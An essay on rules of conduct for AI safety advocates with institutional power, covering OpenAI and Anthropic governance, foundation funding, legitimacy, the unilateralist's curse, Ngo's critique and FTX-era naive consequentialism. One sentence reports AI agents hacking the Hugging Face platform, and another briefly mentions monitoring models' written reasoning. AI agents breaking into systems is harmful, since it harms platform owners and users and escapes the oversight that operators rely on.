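# Rules of conduct for AI safety advocates who hold institutional power

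## Who holds the power, and what would count as a rule

AI safety advocates are people whose stated aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, whoever employs them. Fifteen years ago they were a few researchers, philosophers and donors who wrote mostly for one another. Some of them now hold institutional power, meaning influence that comes with a post or a budget, such as a seat on a company board, a government job, or control of a foundation's grants. Colleagues and critics have proposed rules for people in those positions, such as being honest, disclosing who pays whom, and stepping aside when they have a conflict of interest.

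Much of AI safety's early money and many of its people came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. EA has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The movement is growing again after being damaged by the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been EA's best-known public figure. EA and AI safety only partly overlap. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, points out that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was by most accounts a key figure in EA's early days but now keeps his distance from it. The EA label is therefore not a reliable sign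 of who has power over AI, and it makes more sense to look at the posts people hold.

### Boards, foundations, government posts and policy organisations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation controls it although it owns a minority of the shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put its stake at 26%, plus a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a set milestone. According to figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), these holdings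 were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, roughly four thousand times the Foundation's grants that year. A director of the Foundation therefore helps oversee both an AI company and, potentially, one of the largest charities in the world.

One of those directors is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a place on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practice across OpenAI, and a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Advocates serve alongside people of quite different backgrounds. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported the arrival of the heads of Nubank and BNY in July 2026.

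Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides control in a more complicated way. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who own no part of the company but hold a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public. The seven co-founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according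 to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The same article reports that the founders' share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

How much the trust can do in practice is disputed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026, four of which the trust had the right to fill. One of those four was empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three who were not, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could therefore appoint a majority, but its appointees did not yet make up one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and judged that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety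 body". The trust's membership supports that judgment. After the appointment described in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest backer of AI safety work among foundations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give about $2 billion in 2026, across global health, animal welfare and AI. A single grant can set up an institution. Coefficient helped to start Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and gave it $36 million in November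 2025. The following summer, OpenAI asked Redwood to analyse a breach in which AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

The government posts are fewer and mostly technical. Christiano also holds one of these, as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models. Berger said in the same interview that such government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that the experts philanthropy funds now are the sort of people regulators could hire later. He meant this as an argument for philanthropy, but a suspicious reader could take it as a description of how a foundation comes to staff a regulator.

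Policy organisations work closer to legislators. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with early funding from Open Philanthropy, recruits people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow has almost no formal authority but gains influence by being the one person in the office who knows the subject.

Some people have ties to more than one of these places. Richard Fontaine is an Anthropic trustee and runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this is improper in itself, and some overlap is inevitable in a small field of specialists. But it means that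 people in these posts often have an employer, a former employer, a funder or a spouse with a stake in their decisions.

### Three senses of legitimacy

People who argue over whether advocates use their power legitimately often mean different things by the word, which has at least three senses. The first is legal authority, the right under a law, charter or contract to make a decision. The second is fair procedure, which means that the decision-makers gave notice, listened to the people with a stake and looked at the evidence before making up their minds. The third is acceptance, which means that the people who must live with the decision treat it as one they ought to follow.

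Legal authority, fair procedure, acceptance by the people affected and practical influence can each exist without the others. For example, the rules of a block of flats might let the chair of the residents' committee hire contractors. If the chair gives the roof job to a cousin's firm and tells nobody, the chair has acted with legal authority but the procedure was unfair. The residents accept the result because the leaks have stopped, until they hear about the cousin. The next year, a new chair collects three quotes, holds a meeting and wins the vote by eleven to nine. Authority and procedure are both sound, but nine households refuse to pay. Meanwhile, when a pipe bursts, everybody obeys the retired builder on the ground floor, who holds no office.

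AI institutions differ in the same ways. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Anthropic's trust has strong legal authority because its power to elect directors is part of the company's share structure. Its procedure is harder to assess from outside. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and in October loops complained that the agreement governing the trust was still unpublished. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee that nominates board members, but a company controlled by one shareholder may opt out. Anthropic opted out and put its own president on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Investors who bought shares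 in November could at least read those terms first. The billions of other people Anthropic expects its technology to affect had no say, and nobody has devised a procedure for giving them one.

Acceptance is also where advocates are now most exposed. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration turned on effective altruism in September 2026. A White House memo accused the movement of putting shrimp before families. Citing a foundation's legal right to spend its own money does not answer such an attack.

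Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, had predicted something like this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence inside governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He granted that nobody gets anything done without some of this. But outsiders cannot inspect motives, and good arguments so often serve as cover for ambition that people sensibly judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, so even sincere arguments provoke backlash.

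A later commenter on the essay objected that Ngo had underestimated American party politics. The commenter argued that any issue that becomes prominent enough will split the parties, so better behavior by advocates would have changed little. The objection has some force after the events of 2026. If it is right, a group's popularity or unpopularity is weak evidence of how well it behaved. Rules of conduct need some other standard, and most proposed standards draw on authority and procedure. A decision has "procedural legitimacy," which combines the two, when the people entitled to make it did so through a fair process.

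### The proposed rules

Ngo ended by advising advocates to put more weight on legitimacy, by which he meant informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating. He also said they should care less about whether a decision-maker already worries about AI and more about whether that person is competent, because competent people will start to worry as the risks become clearer. Finally, he said they should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, because thinking this way makes other people look like obstacles to control.

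Other rules come from essays, an open letter, a company charter and critics. Christiano argued for integrity in a 2016 essay, *Integrity for Consequentialists*. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, demanded plain speaking about risk in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to criticise in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The demand for openness about joint action comes largely from opponents, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, who describes EA-linked groups as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks was making an accusation, from which one can infer the rule that groups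 acting together should say so.

| Rule | What it asks | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Behave as you have led others to expect, even when breaking faith looks useful | Christiano |
| Honesty | Say what you believe about the risks, and keep public commitments | Leahy and Alfour |
| Disclosure | Make affiliations, funding and governing documents public | Critics of foundation-funded policy staff; loops, for Anthropic's trust |
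| Open coordination | Do not hide that you are acting together, or who pays | Implied by critics such as Sacks |
| Proper procedure | Let the people entitled to decide do so, through a fair process | Ngo, within a broader appeal to legitimacy |
| Recusal and giving up roles | Stand aside where interests conflict; leave the post if that is not enough | The OpenAI Foundation, for Christiano's two posts |
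| Freedom to criticise | Do not buy or compel silence from staff or grantees | Signatories of *A Right to Warn* |
| Cooperation | Work with rivals and with people who hold other values | OpenAI's charter; Ngo |

These rules do not all bind the same people. An individual can decide to be honest at any time, but freedom to criticise depends on employers and funders, who control the contracts and the money. An advocate without a senior post can do little except ask for that freedom.

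### Adopted rules and enforced rules

Many people endorse all eight rules in general terms, but that is very weak evidence of how they act. It is more informative to ask whether anyone wrote a rule down, who accepted it, who checks whether people comply, and whether anyone has ever lost anything for breaking it, such as a job, a board seat or a grant.

A rule is an adopted norm when an identifiable person or body has publicly accepted it as binding on itself. It is an enforced norm when, in addition, someone checked compliance and a breach had consequences for the violator. Ngo's advice is neither, because many people read his essay but agreeing with it binds nobody. Christiano's recusal is a firmer commitment. A note at the foot of the OpenAI Foundation's announcement commits him, as a government adviser, to stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Those terms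 are specific enough to make a breach identifiable, but the note doesn't name anyone to check whether he complies.

The independence of Anthropic's trustees is a more awkward case. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, and when it appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, it stated flatly that trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026). So the company has accepted the rule in writing. For years, only Anthropic and the trustees were in a position to check whether it was being followed. The stock market listing changed that somewhat, because the claim about the trustees now appears in a registration filing, and American securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in such filings. But this claim is harder to sue over because Anthropic described an intention rather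 than a fact, telling investors that the trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body of financially disinterested trustees.

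## Why someone who fears catastrophe should accept limits

Most of these rules reduce the advocate's influence. A director who steps aside from a decision loses a vote on it, and a foundation that discloses its grants gives its critics a list of targets. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people may well ask why they should give up anything that might help prevent it. One answer is that conspicuous attempts to gain power provoke resistance. Another is that well-meaning people who act alone make too many mistakes, even when each of them has good judgment. People who seek power for a cause can also end up working against it without noticing.

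### Backlash

Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community gathers power more than most advocacy groups do, and gave three reasons. Its members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps bring about almost any consequence. They feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. They have also concentrated on a fairly uniform elite, while older movements such as environmentalism have a broader membership.

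He added that society pushes back against people who gather power. His examples included public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of companies that withhold their models, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and a new movement for open-source AI and faster progress. He didn't think advocates should always avoid such reactions, since avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself. But the damage from these reactions accumulates, and it encourages an "us vs them" attitude that makes it harder for either side to see when the other is right.

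He also expected the struggles to get harder. While few people thought AI mattered, control over it was easy to gain, and advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. As more people see AI as a source of power, the struggles over it will attract people who are extremely good at winning them. An advocate whose plan depends on outmanoeuvring everyone else will therefore face stronger opponents each year.

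This explains why Ngo's remedies, legitimacy and competence, do not require advocates to hold the power themselves. It also explains why he warned against trying to "ensure" a good outcome, perhaps the essay's most important practical lesson in his view. People resist attempts to control them, and their resistance worries the would-be controller, who then tries to control them even more. Ngo told readers to avoid this mindset "unless you're literally the US President (and maybe not even then)". He advised everyone else to aim for contributions that make a good outcome more likely if the wider world cooperates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants.

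One objection is that people resent broken norms but don't much mind influence itself. Harvard and the trading firm Jane Street recruit far more elite students than EA groups do, and neither is accused of plotting to run the world. On this view, AI safety attracts hostility because of specific offences, such as the financial and campaign finance crimes at FTX, and because its members can't credibly promise not to disempower anyone else. Ngo conceded part of this. He agreed that a good theory has to explain what sets off the hostility, and suggested three triggers: a broad political agenda, opaque dealings with other powerful people, and unlimited room to expand. Jane Street has the narrow, ordinary aim of making money. But the Gates Foundation mostly funds work that nearly everyone approves of, and it still features in all sorts of conspiracy theories.

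This disagreement affects how much power the rules should let an advocate hold. An advocate who behaves well can safely hold a lot if broken norms cause the backlash, but if power itself causes it, good behaviour will help only a little and the advocate needs to hold less. The Gates case suggests that good behaviour is an incomplete defence, though disclosure could at least address the opaque dealings.

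The commenter who thought American politics would have polarised AI anyway had a more fundamental objection. They blamed the way voters' social identities now line up with their parties, and thought only electoral reform could fix it. In their view, advocates must accept some division because they need prominence to get laws passed. If that is right, restraint can't win approval from both parties, and fear of backlash becomes a weaker reason for it. The other two arguments for restraint would be unaffected, because they concern the advocate's own errors.

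Ngo's job at OpenAI was another reason for suspicion, because the company stood to gain from a safety community with less influence. He disclosed the job and said the company had not reviewed the essay. He also said he had focused on advocates because the public already expects companies to seek power. This is a weak defence, since people can expect a company to chase profits without realising how much power the leading AI companies hope to have. But Ngo made the argument again after he left, in harsher terms and with OpenAI among the targets, so loyalty to his employer is a poor explanation for it.

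### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can make sense even when everyone means well and there is no backlash to fear. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several people can each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If the act is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But any one of them can go ahead, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the benefits. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm.

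The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that n people each have a probability p of misjudging a harmful act as good, and that their errors are independent. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The harmful act therefore happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful action, and any one of them can carry it out alone, the chance that it happens is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

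Now suppose that the five agree to act only if a majority is in favour. The harmful act then goes ahead only if at least three of them are wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The vote also rarely blocks a good act. If each person recognises a good act 90% of the time, the majority will approve it 99% of the time.

All this assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Five people who studied under the same teachers, read the same essays and depend on the same funder may well make the same mistake together. If their errors always coincide, the harmful act happens 10% of the time with or without a vote. For an intermediate case, suppose that all five share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half.

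| Errors | Harmful act happens if each acts alone | Harmful act happens under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Voting is still much better in the intermediate case, but more than nine-tenths of its remaining failures come from shared mistakes. A board whose directors all came from the same movement would get much less protection from its votes than the number of directors suggests. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made the same point about a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so that their apparent consensus is only one opinion. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", developing their own views but pooling them before doing anything important.

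Bostrom and colleagues recommend something close to this. Under their "principle of conformity", people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by sharing their reasoning, by discounting their own estimate because it is probably the highest, or by deferring to a law, a custom or a vote. American microbiologists did the last of these in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines.

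Deciding who should get a vote is harder. Limiting the vote to people able to act leaves out everyone else the decision affects, and also those who could have acquired the ability but never tried because they thought the project was a bad idea. For example, a vote among the heads of the leading AI companies on whether to train a more powerful model would exclude nearly everyone who thought founding such a company was a mistake.

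The curse also applies when any one person can block something, so it isn't always an argument for caution. If five people each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, the group will reject it 41% of the time. Someone who is alone in objecting therefore has as much reason to doubt their judgment as someone who is alone in wanting to go ahead.

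Thoughtful enough people can reduce the problem without talking to each other. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes scientists who can each publish a risky paper. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others would all publish whenever the idea looked good to them, their silence means they all think it is bad, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, silence carries no information, and she is back to relying on her own judgment. The stable solution is for each scientist who likes the idea to publish with some fixed probability. For 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, and who think publishing wrongly is as bad as wrongly staying silent, that probability is about 15%. In this model, a harmful paper still comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows a first impression and less than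 2% if they decide by majority vote.

A stronger objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that humans already conform too much. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that where other pressures already suppress independent action, the curse may bring the amount of it closer to the right level.

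That concession affects whom the principle should bind. A junior employee thinking of exposing a company's misconduct is already deterred by the risk of losing their career and friends and of facing a legal fight. A foundation with billions of dollars, or a founder with a controlling share, has much less to deter them. The argument from the curse is therefore strongest for people with institutional power, and it would be a mistake to use it mainly to keep their subordinates quiet.

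### Working against one's own aims

By 2026 Ngo had resigned from OpenAI, and the podcast Manifold introduced him as an independent researcher. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argued that safety researchers had helped speed up the technology they feared. He called this "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Christiano and other safety researchers justified this work as a first step towards supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly. It also turned raw language models into products that people wanted to talk to. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Researchers with safety motives also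 worked on WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the field.

Some advocates defended faster AI progress by arguing that using up the easy gains now would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that they applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. He blames a habit of justifying decisions by comparing their effects with what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe that alternative, so it is easy to imagine one that makes taking a prestigious job look right.

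In reply to the essay, the head of the Anthropic team that works on supervising advanced AI accepted that the team's approach resembled Christiano's and ought to change if his had made things worse, but said that Ngo had not shown this. The team's head argued that any progress in getting AI to do what people want will make it easier to sell, so a commercial boost proves little, and that things could be much worse if, for instance, models did not write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck, and that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals.

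That answer is also a problem for Ngo. His claim that researchers achieved the opposite of their aims compares the real world with one in which they acted differently. A commenter on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, the first essay in the series, asked how he was assessing that alternative, and he has no good estimate of it. But a narrower criticism still holds. If an argument could have justified almost any decision, the people relying on it could not have used it to notice that they were going wrong, however things turned out. Ngo proposed three standards to provide the missing check.

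The first standard is to choose as if you were deciding for many people besides yourself. Others may copy you, and people with similar training may reach the same decision independently. A researcher might want to join a company they consider reckless in order to soften its behaviour. One such person might do some good, but fifty with the same idea would give the company a talented workforce and a better reputation. Ngo thinks people should err on the side of applying this standard too often, because even when they lose something by it, they become easier to trust.

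He also wants people to state their "cruxes", the beliefs on which a decision depends, and to say so publicly when events disprove them or when they change their minds. Outsiders can then compare the stated beliefs with what happens and catch some of the shared errors that a vote inside the group can't. Individuals should do this in their own names, because a group statement tends to leave nobody accountable. Ngo argues, for example, that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have held him to it when the company began to advance them.

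The last standard is enough integrity to move away from money, prestige or power at least some of the time. Ngo praises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for keeping its research private by default when it feared that publishing would speed up AI. He gives Christiano only modest credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because that exchanged one kind of power for another. In September 2026 he responded more sharply to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Ngo wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways", and that he took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies.

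This last charge is a prediction, and Christiano's public remarks as a director will show whether it was fair. Ngo says he has no objection to people who care about AI risk having significant power, so long as they acquire it honestly and have the integrity to match. But the case also shows that the standard of "sometimes" giving up power is too vague to help anyone decide which post to refuse. A seat on the board that controls OpenAI might be a post that a conscientious person should take.

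### One-sided disarmament

AI companies lobby, recruit and raise money without holding themselves to these limits. If only the advocates hold back, the decisions may fall to people who worry less about catastrophe. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a response to Ngo, argues that preventing disaster takes far more political power than advocates have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted safety frameworks of some kind, but this did not lead Elon Musk's xAI to regulate itself in the same way. Ngo thinks that trying to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously repeats past mistakes. The response presents it as one of the few ways to restrain a company like xAI.

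Restraint can also shrink the groups that practise it. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, commenting on Ngo's 2026 essay, recalled that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable. It chose not to write them up, received almost no credit, and struggled to keep staff and find funding, although its finances improved in 2026. The commenter added that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI, then leaving and warning the public, and that someone with the foresight never to join might have gone unnoticed.

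Ngo replied that a community which gives people credit for steps they chose not to take will achieve more in the long run, and that it is fine for such a community to stay small. This seems optimistic because, as another commenter pointed out, anyone can claim to have refrained from something. Ngo also acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifice from a comfortable position, with money and prestige he had earned at OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice.

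One better reply to the disarmament objection is that most of the proposed rules limit how advocates use their influence, not how much they have. A foundation can openly disclose whom it pays and still lobby as hard as any company. The objection is strong against a demand to turn down board seats and money, but much weaker against a demand for honesty or disclosure.

Companies also gain less from unrestrained spending than the objection assumes. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that political money galvanises opponents when it flows too narrowly and visibly, and reports that high-profile industry spending has led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. He expects safety money to have similar effects if it all goes through a handful of like-minded organisations.

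Restraint can also be conditional. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests pledges, including pledges by employees of AI companies, that take effect only once enough people have signed, so nobody gives anything up alone. In moral trade, people with different values exchange concessions, so neither side gives something up for nothing.

But someone still has to keep a conditional promise when breaking it looks useful. In the discussion of Ngo's first retrospective, one commenter doubted that firm principles help, since people can rationalise by choosing convenient principles as easily as by doing convenient calculations. Another replied that a community's rules are hard to change once it has settled on them, so it takes more effort to bend them to suit yourself. Estimates of consequences shift with every piece of news, so someone who decides that they should join the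 AI company after all can present this as a response to new evidence, and may well believe it. Flat rules against fraud and deceit for good ends are motivated by the same worry.

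## Integrity after FTX and the rejection of naive consequentialism

The best-known fraud by someone who claimed to pursue good ends took place at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. He said he was getting rich to give the money away, an idea he took up as a student after meeting the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to the 2009 launch of Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income.

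Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety through grants and an investment. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for work on AI risk and other long-term threats to humanity. MacAskill was an adviser to the fund. The same year, Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers asked for their deposits back and the exchange could not pay. Sam Bankman-Fried had told them their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he controlled, and falsified records to hide the transfers. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan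 sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year.

A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court for a new trial and for relief from an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

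Bankman-Fried's main legal argument is that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and would eventually have covered what customers were owed. The appeals court answered that this would not have been a defence, because FTX's customers were victims of fraud from the moment he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). So the law does not excuse fraud on the grounds that the money might have been returned. Many of the ethical rules that advocates cite against fraud are less categorical, because they themselves rest on consequences.

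### Double or nothing at 51%

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, by creating a second one elsewhere, and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the new Earth added as much value as the old one. Cowen asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing, and he was willing to.

This is alarming because the expected value grows with each round while the chance of having any money left shrinks. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so after n rounds it is 1.02^n times the starting amount. But the player has anything left only after winning every round, which has probability 0.51^n.

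| Rounds played | Expected value (start = 1) | Amount after winning every round | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% |

After ten rounds, the expected gain of 22% comes entirely from about one player in 840, who has 1,024 times the original stake. The others have nothing. Someone who cares only about expected value still has a reason to play an eleventh round, and anyone who follows that reasoning indefinitely is certain to end up with nothing.

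A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, doesn't have to accept the bet. A donor usually funds the best projects first, so the tenth billion dollars does less good than the first. On the common assumption that the value of money rises with its logarithm, the best stake at these odds is 2% of what the player has. Bankman-Fried's answer assumed that each addition is worth as much as the one before, which is more plausible for whole Earths than for grant money.

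A person who loses their own fortune on this bet has been reckless but hasn't defrauded anyone. The same attitude is much more dangerous when the stake belongs to other people who haven't agreed to the bet, because the bettor would probably lose the stake by asking them and so has a reason not to ask.

Critics call this kind of thinking "naive consequentialism", which means judging each act only by its directly calculated results while ignoring rules, trust and one's own errors. A forum post, *“Naive Consequentialism” as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2025), illustrates it with a doctor who kills one patient to save two others with her organs. Consequentialists usually reply that such doctors would destroy trust in medicine, so the killing would do more harm than good.

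The possibility of error matters as much as trust. Cowen specified a 51% chance of winning, but a trader has to estimate the odds. If the true chance is 49%, each round loses 2% on average, and the expected value after ten rounds is 82% of the original stake. A trader who overestimates the odds by just two percentage points could therefore keep repeating a bet that isn't worth taking even once.

### Distrusting one's own good reasons

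Fourteen years before FTX failed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an evolutionary explanation for this kind of error in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argues that ancestors who sincerely believed they would rule better than the current chief, seized power and then enjoyed its benefits left more descendants. People today may therefore have inherited a tendency to see their own advancement as good for everybody. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

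If someone stands to gain from taking power by foul means, the fact that doing so seems altruistic to them is therefore poor evidence that it is. Introspection can't correct this, because the distorted judgment feels like a plain fact about the world. Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe. He chose "would" over "seems" because anyone tempted to break a rule that said "seems" will insist that the benefit is real in their case.

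Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which killing one person will certainly save five. Yudkowsky offered the reply that a human being can't be as certain as the case requires. He then admitted that this seemed to him like a dodge, since real life does force such choices. For instance, every legal system implicitly accepts that some innocent people will be jailed in order to catch the guilty.

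He also did not think the prohibitions were right in themselves. In his view, "the end does not justify the means" is still consequentialism, applied to ways of thinking instead of single acts. Minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerated how much anything that benefited them would harm others, would need the opposite rule. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

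Yudkowsky rules out fraud because of what happens when people allow themselves exceptions. This is still a firmer objection than saying that fraud backfires, which no longer applies once someone has a convincing plan for getting away with it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the planner would also have to show that their judgment was free of the usual bias, and feeling sure of it wouldn't count as proof.

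The argument fits FTX closely. Bankman-Fried moved other people's money into a fund he controlled, and a biased mind would find reasons for an act like that. Yudkowsky even mentioned that he himself did not steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. But the people who most need the argument are the least likely to be persuaded by it. A trader who has made billions by estimating odds better than his competitors seems to have excellent evidence that his judgment is sound, but success in predicting prices is little evidence of how well he judges his own motives.

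### Choosing as if everyone would know

Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* proposes a consequentialist decision procedure with one added assumption. You imagine the consequences of each option and choose the one you like best, but you pretend that choosing an option makes everyone know that you are "the kind of person who picks that option". You also pretend that they knew this in the past. If you are thinking of revealing a friend's secret, you consider what would have happened if the friend had known that you would reveal it. In many cases, they would never have told you.

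This procedure would have quickly ruled out the fraud at FTX. If customers had known that Bankman-Fried was the kind of person who would hand their deposits to his own hedge fund, few would have deposited anything, and the exchange could hardly have existed. The procedure also ignores the chance of being caught, whereas a naive calculation favours fraud more as secrecy improves.

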